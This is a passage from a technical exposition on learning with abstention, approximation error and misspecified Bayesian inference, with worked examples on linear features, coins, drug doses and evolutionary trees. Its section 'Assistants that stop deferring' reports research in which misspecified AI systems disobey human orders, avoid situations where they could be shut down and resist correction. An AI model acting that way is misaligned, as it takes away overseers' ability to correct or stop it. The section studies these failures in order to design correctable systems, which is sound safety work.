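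- [2,0,0,0], [0,2,0,0], [0,0,2,0] and [0,0,0,2]
- [1,1,1,1], [1,1,−1,−1], [1,−1,1,−1] and [1,−1,−1,1]
- [1,1,1,−1], [1,1,−1,1], [1,−1,1,1] and [−1,1,1,1]

The dot product of two inputs is the sum of the products of their matching features. Each of these inputs has a dot product of 4 with itself and 0, 2 or −2 with any other.

Suppose the true function is 6 at [1,1,1,1] and 0 at the other eleven inputs. The linear function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ gives 4 at [1,1,1,1] and 0, 2 or −2 elsewhere, so it is off by at most 2. The same construction works if the unusual value is at any other input, with that input's features as the weights, and negating the weights handles −6 instead of 6. A class of linear functions thus has an approximation error of only 2 wherever the unusual value is.

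Suppose the designer sets ε = 5, which is 2.5κ. The adversary presents the inputs one at a time and labels each 0. On every new input the truth could still be 6 or −6, and no prediction is within 5 of both, so the learner has to abstain all twelve times. Memorization would also abstain twelve times. The noise-free linear learner would abstain only four times, but if its four labels came from the inputs in the first group, it would answer 0 on the other eight, and one of those answers could be off by 6.

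### Exponentially many nearly perpendicular inputs

In d dimensions, at most d nonzero inputs can be orthogonal to one another, meaning that every pair has a dot product of zero. If the dot products only have to be small, the number of inputs can grow exponentially with d, and the adversary can repeat the twelve-input argument with all of them.

Let every input have length 1, and let η be the largest absolute dot product between two distinct inputs. If the true value is Δ at one input a and 0 at the others, the linear function Δ · (a·x) is exactly right at a and off by at most Δη elsewhere, so the approximation error κ is at most Δη. If ε is less than Δ, the learner has to abstain on every input, because the next value might be Δ or −Δ. If the adversary sets Δ just above ε, it needs inputs with η of about κ/ε.

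A coin-flipping argument shows how many there can be. Set each feature of each input to +1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin flip. The dot product of two inputs is then the share of features on which they match minus the share on which they differ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it falls outside ±η is at most

2 · exp(−dη²/2).

There are fewer than k²/2 pairs among k inputs, so the chance that at least one pair falls outside ±η is less than k² · exp(−dη²/2). If this bound is at most 1, some sequence of flips keeps every pair within ±η, so k can be as large as exp(dη²/4).

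Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use a more cautious version with 8 in place of 4, which requires d ≥ 8 · ln(k)/η². With η = ½, a million inputs fit into 443 dimensions. Substituting κ/ε for η gives the number of abstentions that the adversary can force, approximately

exp( (d/8) · (κ/ε)² ).

The table shows this number for three values of ε. Where it is smaller than d, the table gives d instead, since even an exactly linear function can require one abstention per dimension.

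| Dimensions | Exactly linear truth | ε = 2κ | ε = 4κ | ε = 8κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 6.1 million | at least 500 | at least 500 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | more than 10²⁷ | 6.1 million | at least 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | more than 10¹⁰⁸ | more than 10²⁷ | 6.1 million |

Only the ratio of κ to ε matters, so a better class doesn't help if the designer asks for proportionally better accuracy. Each time the number of dimensions d quadruples, the designer has to double ε to keep the number of abstentions the same, so ε has to grow roughly in proportion to √d to keep abstentions from growing exponentially.

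Lattimore and colleagues prove their bound for a bandit problem, in which a learner tries actions with known features and unknown rewards until it can name one that is nearly the best. This learner chooses which inputs to label, possibly at random, but still needs (k + 1)/2 labels on average to find the one unusual value among k. For 6.1 million inputs, that is about three million labels. KWIK's adversarial ordering therefore accounts for only about half of the labels KWIK requires.

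The core of the argument comes from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2020), *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, who study an agent that makes H decisions in a row. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths. Suppose that only one path earns a reward, of 1. Putting k = 2^H into the lemma gives an approximation error of about 2.4 · √(H/d), which is 0.24 for H = 20 and d = 2,000 dimensions. At errors of order √(H/d), Du and colleagues prove that the agent needs a number of trial runs exponential in H, even if it knows where each action leads and only the rewards are unknown. They also show that the agent may need exponentially many runs when the best choice of action is an exactly linear function of the features. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers that last bound as a special case of a more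 general theorem.

Du and colleagues prove the same limit for agents that learn an approximately linear model of their environment. By Szita and Szepesvári's first finding, a sufficiently accurate and efficient agnostic KWIK learner would give an efficient agent, so no such learner can exist where no efficient agent does. Du and colleagues also remark that, even for standard KWIK, nobody knows in general how to build the learner that such an agent requires.

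It is less clear how often real problems are this hard. Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological, since almost any way of computing features produces a hard case. Random directions also work, as the coin flips show. But the bound requires an environment that contains millions of nearly perpendicular inputs, with an unusual value at one of them. If the inputs that occur in practice lie close to a few directions, labels for some reveal much more about the others.

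Lattimore and colleagues give a way to check this for a particular set of inputs. For q labels, let λ be the largest value a linear function can reach on any input in the set while staying between −1 and 1 on q of them, with those q chosen to make λ as small as possible. No learner can always keep its error below κ(1 + λ) with q labels, and one that chooses its inputs well can guarantee any error above κ(1 + 2λ). For the twelve inputs, λ is 2 for every q from four to eleven, so even eleven labels cannot guarantee an error below 3κ, which is 6.

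### Fewer labels at the price of larger errors

Four labels guarantee an error of at most 6 on the twelve inputs. Suppose the learner has labels for the four inputs in the first group. The input [1,1,1,1] is half their sum, so the learner predicts half the sum of their labels. Each label may differ from the closest linear function by 2, and with four weights of ½ these differences add up to at most 4. The true value at [1,1,1,1] may differ from the linear function by another 2, which brings the total to 6. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5.9 can require twelve labels.

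The size of the error depends on the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. With d perpendicular inputs of the same length as the new one, this sum is at most √d, or 2 in the example. Using a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960, Lattimore and colleagues show that any finite set of inputs that spans d dimensions contains a small core set with nearly the same property. The core set has at most 4d · ln(ln d) + 16 members, and no other input requires weights that add up to more than √(2d). Labelling the core set and fitting a linear function to it by weighted least squares gives predictions that are everywhere within

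κ · (1 + √(2d))

of the truth. For 500 dimensions, this takes at most 3,670 labels and gives an error of at most about 33κ. An accuracy of 2κ could require more than six million.

Errors in the labels grow by the same factor, √(2d). If each core label is off by up to β, the bound on the prediction error becomes κ + (κ + β) · √(2d). When labels are noisy, the learner therefore has to repeat each one enough times to make its average very accurate.

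A KWIK learner can't query a core set, because the adversary chooses the inputs. It can instead use a stricter version of the noise-free linear method, which also abstains if every way of writing the new input as a linear combination of the stored inputs has squared weights that sum to more than 1. With n stored inputs, the absolute values of the weights used for any answer then sum to at most √n, so every answer is within κ(1 + √n) of the truth.

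In the surcharge example, the edge [0,1,1] is [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], so the weights are 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 2, so the stricter learner abstains and observes the true cost of 2, where the original learner predicted 6. The stricter learner also abstains on [0,10,10], for which the weights would be 10 and −10.

The number of abstentions stays manageable if the features have a limited range. Suppose each feature is −1, 0 or 1. An abstention on an input that adds a new direction can happen at most d times. Any other abstention at least doubles a determinant that measures how well the stored inputs cover the space, and this determinant can't exceed n^d. The total number of abstentions n therefore satisfies

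n ≤ d · (1 + log₂ n).

For 500 dimensions, that allows about 6,900 abstentions, and the error is at most about 84κ. The learner needs nearly twice as many labels as the core set, and its error bound is about two and a half times as large, because it cannot choose its inputs.

Whether an error of 84κ is acceptable depends on the problem. If the true values range from −1 to 1 and κ is 0.001, the error is at most 0.084, which may be good enough. If κ is 0.02, the bound is 1.7, which is worse than the error of at most 1 from always answering 0. In reinforcement learning, the errors also build up over time. Lattimore and colleagues consider an agent that discounts rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step, and their bound on its loss is of order κ√d/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, 500 dimensions and κ = 0.001, the bound is about 2.2 before constants, while the largest possible total reward is 10.

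The factor of √d is a cost of requiring accuracy on every input. If the inputs come at random from a fixed distribution and only the average error matters, ordinary least squares on n examples has an expected squared error of order

d/n + κ²,

under mild conditions on the inputs. The dimension does not multiply κ here, so with enough data the typical error is close to κ. If one of 6.1 million equally likely inputs has an unusual value, a learner that ignores it is wrong once in 6.1 million predictions. Under KWIK, the adversary can present that input straight away, and one bad prediction makes the whole run a failure.

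### Choosing a value for κ

The modified enumeration algorithm uses κ to decide which hypotheses to delete, so setting it too low brings back the original problem. Suppose the two hypotheses are "every trip costs 10" and "every trip costs 16", and the designer sets κ = 1. Nearly every trip costs 10, but the first trip costs 15.2. The algorithm deletes the 10 hypothesis and then predicts 16 for every trip without abstaining, which is wrong by 6 whenever a trip costs 10. The true approximation error was 5.2, the better hypothesis's error on the first trip.

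The stricter linear learner does not use κ, and its limit on abstentions holds whatever the true function is. But the designer still needs κ to know how large the learner's errors might be. A similar difficulty arises in contextual bandits, where part of each input comes from the environment, as in KWIK. Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB, a widely used algorithm for this problem, can fail when the rewards are only approximately linear. Their correction requires knowing the approximation error, and they leave open whether an algorithm can do equally well without knowing it.

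The learner cannot determine κ from the labels in advance. On the twelve inputs, eleven labels of 0 fit a linear function perfectly, which suggests that κ is 0, but the twelfth label can still be 6. An upper limit on κ has to come from outside knowledge, such as a physical law known to be nearly linear over the range in question.

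## Bayesian posteriors that become certain of a wrong model

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. After each label, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that label under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. The learner never deletes a hypothesis outright and needs no value for κ.

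For the drug with 5% of labels flipped, h₅₀ now means that doses of 50 or more get the label 1 with probability 0.95 and smaller doses get it with probability 0.05. Each label multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if it agrees with the rule and by 0.05 if it disagrees, so one label changes the odds between two rules by at most a factor of 19. Suppose all 100 thresholds start with equal probability and the first label is a wrong 0 at 80 units. Enumeration would permanently delete the true rule, while the Bayesian learner leaves 17% of the posterior on the 80 rules with t ≤ 80. Three correct labels at the same dose raise that to 99.9%.

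Such a learner commonly abstains in one of two ways. It can output ⊥ when hypotheses that still have substantial probability give different answers, which is a softer version of enumeration. Or it can average the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior, and output ⊥ when the average is too close to ½. After the wrong label at 80, 13% of the posterior is on rules under which a dose of 60 helps, and the averaged probability of the label 1 is about 17%. A learner that answers only when this average is above 90% or below 10% abstains here, where enumeration made a confident error.

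This kind of abstention has its own guarantee. If the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, then predictions to which the learner gives a probability of 95% are right 95% of the time. The guarantee follows from Bayes' rule and assumes that the prior gives weight to the true hypothesis.

### A thousand labels on the toxic drug

Suppose now that the drug helps only from 50 to 80 units and that the learner has 1,000 labels, about ten for each dose. At a dose of 50, h₅₀ matches about nine more labels than h₅₁, so the odds in its favor are about 19⁹, or 320 billion, to one. Against h₁₀₀, the next-best kind of rule, the odds are about 19¹⁰⁸ to one. In a typical run the learner is practically certain of h₅₀, so it answers at every dose and gives a 95% probability that 90 units will help, although the true probability of the label 1 there is 5%. With the same number of labels, LESS abstained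 on 64 doses and made one error, whereas the Bayesian learner recommends all twenty toxic doses.

The learner has seen about 200 labels from the toxic doses, and about 190 of them were 0. These labels have little effect because the posterior compares hypotheses only with each other. Every threshold up to 81 is wrong on the same twenty doses, so the factors for those doses cancel when the learner compares two of these rules. Thresholds above 81 are right on some of the toxic doses but wrong on a larger number of doses that help. The rule h₅₀ disagrees with about 230 of the 1,000 labels, though with 5% noise a correct rule should disagree with about 50. A posterior predictive check would reveal this mismatch by comparing the labels with what h₅₀ predicts, but Bayes' rule doesn't make that comparison.

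### Which hypothesis the posterior settles on

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a hypothesis Q is from the true distribution P. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that they give to an outcome x, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.4, it is ½ ln(0.5/0.4) + ½ ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.0204.

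On average, each independent observation adds D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁) to the log odds of Q₁ over Q₂. If Q₁ has the smaller divergence, its odds therefore grow exponentially with the number of observations, even if it describes the data poorly. Berk showed in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) extended this to hypotheses with continuous parameters, such as the slope of a line. They proved that the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting parameter, whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), their theorem requires the log-likelihood to be nearly quadratic close to that parameter and the posterior to concentrate there at a matching rate. Brunel's *Bernstein-von Mises theorem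 for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the usual smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood and log-prior are both concave. The width depends on the number of observations and the shape of the likelihood, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that its center is near the truth.

### Two equally wrong coins

When two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the average change in the log odds is zero, and it might seem that the posterior should stay near 50% for each. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that it does the opposite. Their coin is fair, and the two hypotheses are that heads has probability 0.4 or 0.6. With equal prior probabilities, the log odds in favor of 0.6 are

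(heads − tails) × ln 1.5.

The difference between heads and tails averages zero, but its typical size after n flips is √n, or 100 after 10,000 flips. A difference of 12 is enough to give one hypothesis more than 99% of the posterior, since 1.5¹² is about 130. So 5,006 heads and 4,994 tails, a nearly perfect result for a fair coin, make the learner more than 99% sure that the coin favors heads. After 10,000 flips, the posterior is between 1% and 99% in only 8.76% of runs. In the other 91%, the learner is nearly certain of one of two equally wrong values.

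If the designer asked for an accuracy of 0.05, both values would fail, because each is off by 0.1. A learner that abstained whenever both hypotheses remained plausible would be safe early on, when the posterior is often still divided, but would start making errors as more data arrived. After 738 flips, the KWIK coin learner would reach an accuracy of 0.05 in at least 95% of runs.

The posterior can be just as misleading when the two hypotheses are almost equally wrong. If they are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, and the posterior eventually favors it. But after 1,000 flips, 14.8% of runs give 0.6 a posterior probability above 99%. The share of such runs stays above 1% for every number of flips from 36 to 11,611. In Yang and Zhu's words, the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If they are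 0.4 and 0.42, the data favor 0.42 from early on.

### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian analyses of DNA sequences often give species trees probabilities that are too high. The first such analysis gave a probability of 0.9999 to one tree for five species of great apes, based on only 739 positions in the sequences. Since then, probabilities near 100% have been so common that papers often print only the lower ones. Some of these trees have to be wrong, because different assumptions or selections of species lead to conflicting trees, each with nearly full support.

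Each candidate model combines a tree with simplified assumptions about how DNA changes along its branches, so even the model with the right tree is misspecified. In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated sequences for four species in which some positions changed faster than others, then analyzed them as if all positions changed at the same rate. The true tree had a very short internal branch, which makes it hard to tell from the two other possible trees. They generated 1,000 data sets for each sequence length and counted how often a wrong tree received more than 99% posterior probability.

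| Positions in the sequence | Data sets with more than 99% on a wrong tree |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

A biologist who used 10,000 sequence positions instead of 1,000 would have been more likely to be confidently wrong. If the internal branch has zero length, the three trees are equally wrong, and with a long enough sequence one of them, chosen effectively at random, gets nearly all the posterior probability.

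Yang and Zhu suggest that this is a major reason for the implausibly high probabilities in real studies. A rival explanation is that positions in a sequence influence each other, so the data contain less information than the models assume. Yang and Zhu reply that this effect should be strongest in protein-coding DNA, while the more extreme probabilities come from non-coding DNA. Their simulations show that misspecification alone can produce such high probabilities, but not how much it contributes to them in any real data set.

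A strict Bayesian might blame the user for leaving out the true model. Yang and Zhu accept that this position is defensible, but object that an inference method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model. In both of their examples, adding the missing hypothesis (a fair coin or a tree without the internal branch) removes the problem, although biologists may not consider such a tree plausible.

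### A regression that prefers worse models

The coin learner at least ends up with a hypothesis as close to the truth as any in its class. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which the posterior favors hypotheses much worse than the best one, even though the best one has a large share of the prior.

Their learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 features. It considers a series of linear models that use the first p features, for every p from 0 to 50, and each model assumes that the random noise in Y has the same variance everywhere. In the main experiment, the true Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four features, plus noise. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in a longer first version of the paper, describe the two kinds of data they used:

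1. In the correct-model data, all features are random and the noise always has a variance of 1/40, so one of the linear models is exactly true.
2. In the wrong-model data, a fair coin decides the type of each point. Half of the points are "easy": all their features are 0 and Y is exactly 0. The others follow the same rule as before, with a noise variance of 1/20.

The average noise variance is the same in both cases. So is the best model, which has four features with coefficients of 0.1 and gives the correct average of Y for every input. Only the assumption of constant noise is wrong. The easy points look harmless because they lie exactly on the line that the learner should find.

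On the correct-model data, the Bayesian learner did very well, and adding 50 more irrelevant features made no visible difference. On the wrong-model data, the posterior shifted to models with more and more features as data arrived, and these models predicted badly. The learner also underestimated its squared error, so a learner that abstained when its expected error was high would have abstained too seldom. The learner recovered eventually, but with 100 possible features it needed much more data than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence that with infinitely many features it would never recover. They note that they haven't proved this, although Grünwald and Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

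This happens because a mixture of hypotheses can be closer to the truth than any single hypothesis in the class. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 predicts heads with the correct probability of 0.5. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when mixing helps like this and "benign" when it doesn't.

In the regression, many complicated curves can pass close to 0 at the easy points and spread out elsewhere. Their mixture therefore predicts a narrow range of Y at the easy points and a wide range at the others, which matches the true noise better than any single model does. The posterior depends on how much probability the hypotheses gave to the data, so it puts weight on these curves, even though each one describes Y poorly. A theorem by Barron ensures that the mixture will predict nearly as well as the best single model in log loss, but not that the posterior is concentrated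 near that model. Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when a mixture does better on the data than the best model.

### Choosing a learning rate

Their remedy reduces the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is the usual posterior, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Values in between give a tempered posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen show that for small enough η, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different, correctly specified model, in which the best hypothesis of the original class corresponds to the true distribution. Standard theorems then imply that the posterior concentrates around that hypothesis.

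The largest safe value of η depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian method fails, because that method also rewards good mixtures and so picks values close to 1. The SafeBayes algorithm uses a different score:

1. Choose a set of candidate values for η, such as 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points.
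3. Compute the log loss of each hypothesis on the new point, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. Average these losses, weighted by the posterior.
4. Choose the value of η with the lowest total.

Step 3 averages the losses of the individual hypotheses, whereas ordinary Bayesian scoring takes the loss of their averaged prediction. For an equal mixture of the coins 0.4 and 0.6, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and its loss is 0.693 per flip, while the average of the two coins' losses is 0.714. Bad hypotheses can score well as a mixture under ordinary Bayesian scoring, but SafeBayes gives a collection of hypotheses a good score only if most of its members are good.

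On the wrong-model data, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes and quickly found the right number of features. It needed about twice as many points as on the correct-model data, as expected when half of the points carry almost no information. On the correct-model data, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. A smaller η slows learning by a factor of about 1/η, so an η of 0.4 could require 2.5 times as much data.

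The experiments are deliberately unfavorable to standard Bayes, but the problem persisted on a smaller scale when Grünwald and van Ommen moved the easy points elsewhere and gave them a little noise. They also cite work by De Heide on several real data sets for which SafeBayes did substantially better. In the supplement, they acknowledge some misspecification problems that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle.

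### What tempering, coarsening and the sandwich variance restore

Tempering can bring the posterior back to the best hypothesis in the class, but that hypothesis may still be wrong, as in the toxic drug example. There the posterior is already concentrated on the best hypothesis, h₅₀. Even with η = 0.4, the posterior probability of h₅₀ is about 40,000 times that of its neighbor after 1,000 labels, and the learner still recommends 90 units.

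A fixed learning rate doesn't prevent false certainty about the coin either. With η = 0.1, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has to be ten times as large before one hypothesis gets 99% of the posterior probability. The typical difference grows with √n, so this only delays false certainty until there are 100 times as many flips.

Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior makes the learning rate fall as data accumulate. Instead of asking how probable the exact data are under a hypothesis, it asks how probable it is that the hypothesis would produce data close to those observed. With one convenient choice of tolerance, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

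η = α / (α + n),

where the designer sets α. The data then never count for more than α observations. The table compares the three methods on the fair coin, and gives the share of runs in which either 0.4 or 0.6 gets more than 99% of the posterior.

| Flips | Ordinary posterior | Tempered, η = 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 26% | under 0.1% |
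| 100,000 | 97% | 72% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 91% | under 0.1% |

Under coarsening, the posterior approaches 50% for each hypothesis, so a learner that abstains when plausible hypotheses disagree keeps abstaining. But the learner also can't separate similar hypotheses when one of them is true. If the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.51, and the coin is fair, the ordinary posterior eventually concentrates on 0.5, but the coarsened posterior with α = 100 never gives 0.5 more than about 50.5% on average.

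Coarsening helps with the coin because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, but the thresholds for the toxic drug are at different distances from it. Even if α is only 10, so that unlimited data count as ten labels, the rules under which a dose of 90 helps still hold 98% of the posterior, and the averaged probability that it helps is 93%. A learner that answers only when this probability is above 90% or below 10% abstains on doses from 42 to 59 units, where h₅₀ is right, and recommends every toxic dose. LESS with 4,000 labels had the same fault.

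The sandwich variance corrects the posterior's width but not its center. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, explains that under misspecification the posterior's variance no longer matches the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have, and therefore reviews alternatives to the standard posterior. Another example from Yang and Zhu shows the size of the problem. A learner estimates the bias of a fair balance, whose true bias is zero. The measurement errors average zero and have a variance of 1, but the model assumes a variance of 1/9.

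After n measurements, the posterior variance is 1/(9n), but the average of the measurements has a variance of 1/n across data sets. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true bias only 49% of the time. If the learner has to decide whether the bias is positive or negative, it is more than 99% sure of one answer in 44% of data sets, compared with 2% if it used the right variance.

The sandwich formula replaces the posterior variance V⁻¹/n with

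V⁻¹ · W · V⁻¹ / n.

Here V is the curvature of the average log loss at the best parameter, and W is the variance of the log loss's slope across observations. If the model is right, V and W are equal and the formula reduces to the usual variance. For the balance, V is 9 and W is 81, so the formula gives the correct variance, 81/(9 × 9 × n) = 1/n. Tempering with η = 1/9 gives the same result. With several parameters, though, a single learning rate widens the posterior by the same factor in every direction, while the sandwich formula can correct each direction separately.

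The sandwich interval describes the uncertainty about the best parameter in the class. Suppose the true function is x² between 0 and 1, and the learner fits a straight line. The line with the lowest average squared error is x − 1/6, which equals 0.83 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. With enough data, the sandwich interval at x = 1 narrows around 0.83, so a learner that abstains only when the interval is wide will answer 0.83.

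### Assistants that stop deferring

Some AI safety proposals treat a machine's Bayesian uncertainty as a reason for it to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a machine that is trying to satisfy a person's preferences but isn't sure what they are. If the person tells it to stop, the instruction is evidence that its plan was bad, so the machine has a reason to comply even without a rule requiring it to.

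Orders and actions don't always fully reveal a person's preferences, even if the true preference is among the candidates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies an assistant that infers a person's goal from an action. Suppose one goal has a single best action, and another has two equally good best actions, one of which is the same. If the goals start out equally likely and the person takes the shared action, the probability of the first goal rises only to 2/3. Even if the person is perfectly rational, that one action can't settle which goal they have, so an assistant that defers while uncertain has a reason to keep deferring.

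A misspecified model of the person can remove this reason. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a robot that receives an order at each step and can obey or do something else. The person's reward for an action is a weighted sum of the action's features, and the robot infers the weights from past orders. The person usually gives the best order but sometimes makes mistakes. With a correct model, a robot that maximizes expected reward under its posterior does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better by disobeying mistaken orders.

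Suppose the robot is choosing a route and knows only each route's duration and price. The three options take 20, 30 and 40 minutes and cost $2, $3 and $4. The person always orders the 30-minute route because it is the only well-lit one, but lighting is not among the robot's features. No weighting of time and price makes the middle route strictly best, since any weighting that prefers it to one of the other routes prefers the remaining route even more. The robot therefore has to treat the orders as mistakes. Even its best explanation, that the person is indifferent between all three, gives the middle route a probability of only 1/3 each time. A hundred such orders in a row would be practically impossible under every hypothesis the robot has, but the posterior only ranks those hypotheses against each other.

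In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it should and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct model, but it eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features rather than too few.

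An incorrect estimate of how often the person makes mistakes can also change the actions of the robot that uses the full posterior, because it changes how much the orders count relative to the prior. It doesn't affect a robot that uses the weights under which the orders are most probable, since a wrong estimate rescales all the weights by the same factor and leaves the best action the same. The robot that is optimal with a correct model is thus more fragile. The simpler robot should also almost always follow the first order it receives, which helps to detect missing features. Milli and colleagues have it obey for ten rounds while checking, for each order separately, whether it would have followed that order had it been the first. If it often wouldn't have, it keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the check.

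Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of misspecification caused by a programming error. A system can take a risky action or a safe one. The risky action is worth 2 to the person if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while the safe action is always worth 1. The person knows θ, and the system starts out giving each value a probability of ½. The system also assumes that the person gives the best order at least 99% of the time and otherwise chooses an order at random.

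In 90% of cases the programmers have entered the reward for the risky action correctly, as 2 − 52θ. An order to take the safe action then makes sense only if θ is 1, so the system becomes almost certain that the risky action would be disastrous, and obeys. In the other 10%, a sign error makes the reward 2 + 52θ, so the system calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than the safe action. It can explain an order to take the safe action only as a random slip, which is equally likely whatever θ is. It therefore still assigns probability ½ to each value of θ, and disobeys.

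This system remains as uncertain about θ as it was at the start, but obeying isn't worthwhile under any of the possibilities it considers. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1, the person loses 50, which is enough to make the arrangement worse on average than doing nothing, whatever orders the person gives.

Adding a shutdown option doesn't help if the system decides whether to use it, since shutting down gives a reward of 0 and the system expects at least 2 from continuing. If the programmers force it to obey a shutdown order, the person can achieve an average reward of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which the person may shut it down, it will, because it expects that the person might press the button by mistake. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes a correctly programmed system shut itself down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would lose by shutting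 down works if avoiding the button reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button increases its reward even slightly.

The theorems of Hadfield-Menell et al. and Milli et al. do not cover these cases, because they assume a correct posterior over θ. Carey adds that a system that can handle only some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction under other kinds, and that a wrong prior could cause the same failures as the sign error. Carey therefore argues for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong.

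## Making the hypothesis class wide enough to contain the truth

When a class doesn't contain the truth, the natural response is to use a bigger one, and sometimes this adds only a few abstentions. In the path-finding example, adding the product x₁x₂ as a fourth feature lets a linear function include the surcharge, and the learner needs at most four abstentions instead of three. For the drug that is toxic above 80 units, the designer could replace the thresholds with windows, rules under which the drug helps only from dose a to dose b. The labels 0 at dose 49 and 1 at dose 50 leave 51 windows, all starting at 50. If each new dose falls near the middle of the range still in doubt, at most six more labels show that the window ends at 80, and the learner never recommends a toxic dose.

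These repairs work because the designer knows what the old class lacked. If the drug also helps from 10 to 20 units, no single window matches the doses that help. After seeing the labels at 49 and 50, the learner then predicts without abstaining that 15 units won't help. A designer who doesn't know what is missing has to widen the class in every direction.

### What a richer class costs

The widest class contains every function from inputs to labels, so the problem is realizable whatever the drug does. For 100 doses there are 2¹⁰⁰ such functions. For any function that fits the labels so far, and any dose the learner hasn't seen, the class contains another function that differs only at that dose and fits the labels just as well. Functions in the version space therefore disagree about every unseen dose, and the learner abstains on all of them. The enumeration algorithm now only memorizes labels,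 and its KWIK bound is |X|, the number of possible inputs.

For 100 doses that may be acceptable. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, and after a million labels the learner could answer fewer than one in 10²⁴ of them. To answer anything new, a learner has to exclude some functions before it sees any data, and the true function might be one of them.

Much smaller classes can require nearly as many abstentions. A conjunction is a rule that outputs 1 when an input meets every condition on some list, for example that a patient is an adult, has healthy kidneys and takes no blood thinners. If there are n possible conditions, a mistake-bound learner can answer 0 whenever it is unsure and make at most n + 1 mistakes. Each mistake is on a patient whose label is 1, so the learner can rule out every condition that patient fails. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner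 may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions, because it isn't allowed to guess 0 and learns from a label of 0 only that the patient fails at least one required condition.

An example with four conditions, A, B, C and D, shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the list contains either A or B, and either C or D, which leaves four possible rules. A patient who meets only A and C gets a 1 under the rule "A and C" and a 0 under the other three, so a label of 0 eliminates only that rule. An adversary can present three such patients, each matching a different rule, label them all 0 and force three abstentions. With n conditions in n/2 pairs, the same method forces 2^(n/2) − 1 abstentions.

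| Possible conditions | Mistakes, if the learner always answers | Abstentions, if it may never be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 21 | at least 1,023 |
| 40 | at most 41 | at least 1,048,575 |
| 100 | at most 101 | more than 10¹⁵ |

The class of linear functions is infinite, but without noise a learner can learn it with few abstentions, so the size of a class doesn't determine its KWIK bound. Li and colleagues pose the open problem of finding a "dimension" that would predict this bound, as the VC dimension does for PAC learning.

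Their union algorithm widens a class a little while adding a modest number of abstentions. It runs a separate KWIK learner for each of k classes and abstains if any of them abstains or if two of them disagree. They argue that, when labels are free of noise, the number of abstentions is at most the sum of the k separate bounds plus k − 1. A designer who isn't sure which three features matter could run thirty linear learners on thirty different sets of three and abstain at most 30 × 3 + 29 = 119 times, provided one of the thirty classes contains the true function.

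### Why large neural networks don't make realizability free

A neural network with enough parameters can represent almost any function, so a hypothesis class containing everything it can represent behaves like the class of all functions. Parameter settings that fit every training label can still give opposite answers on a new input, and a learner that required unanimity would abstain there. A trained network answers because training has selected one setting. If a designer trains ten networks and trusts them when they agree, the relevant class is those ten. If all ten had learned to sort tanks by brightness, they would agree on the wrong answer for a bright picture of an American tank.

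Taylor and colleagues suggested extending KWIK to neural networks, but expected that this would very likely require different statistical assumptions.

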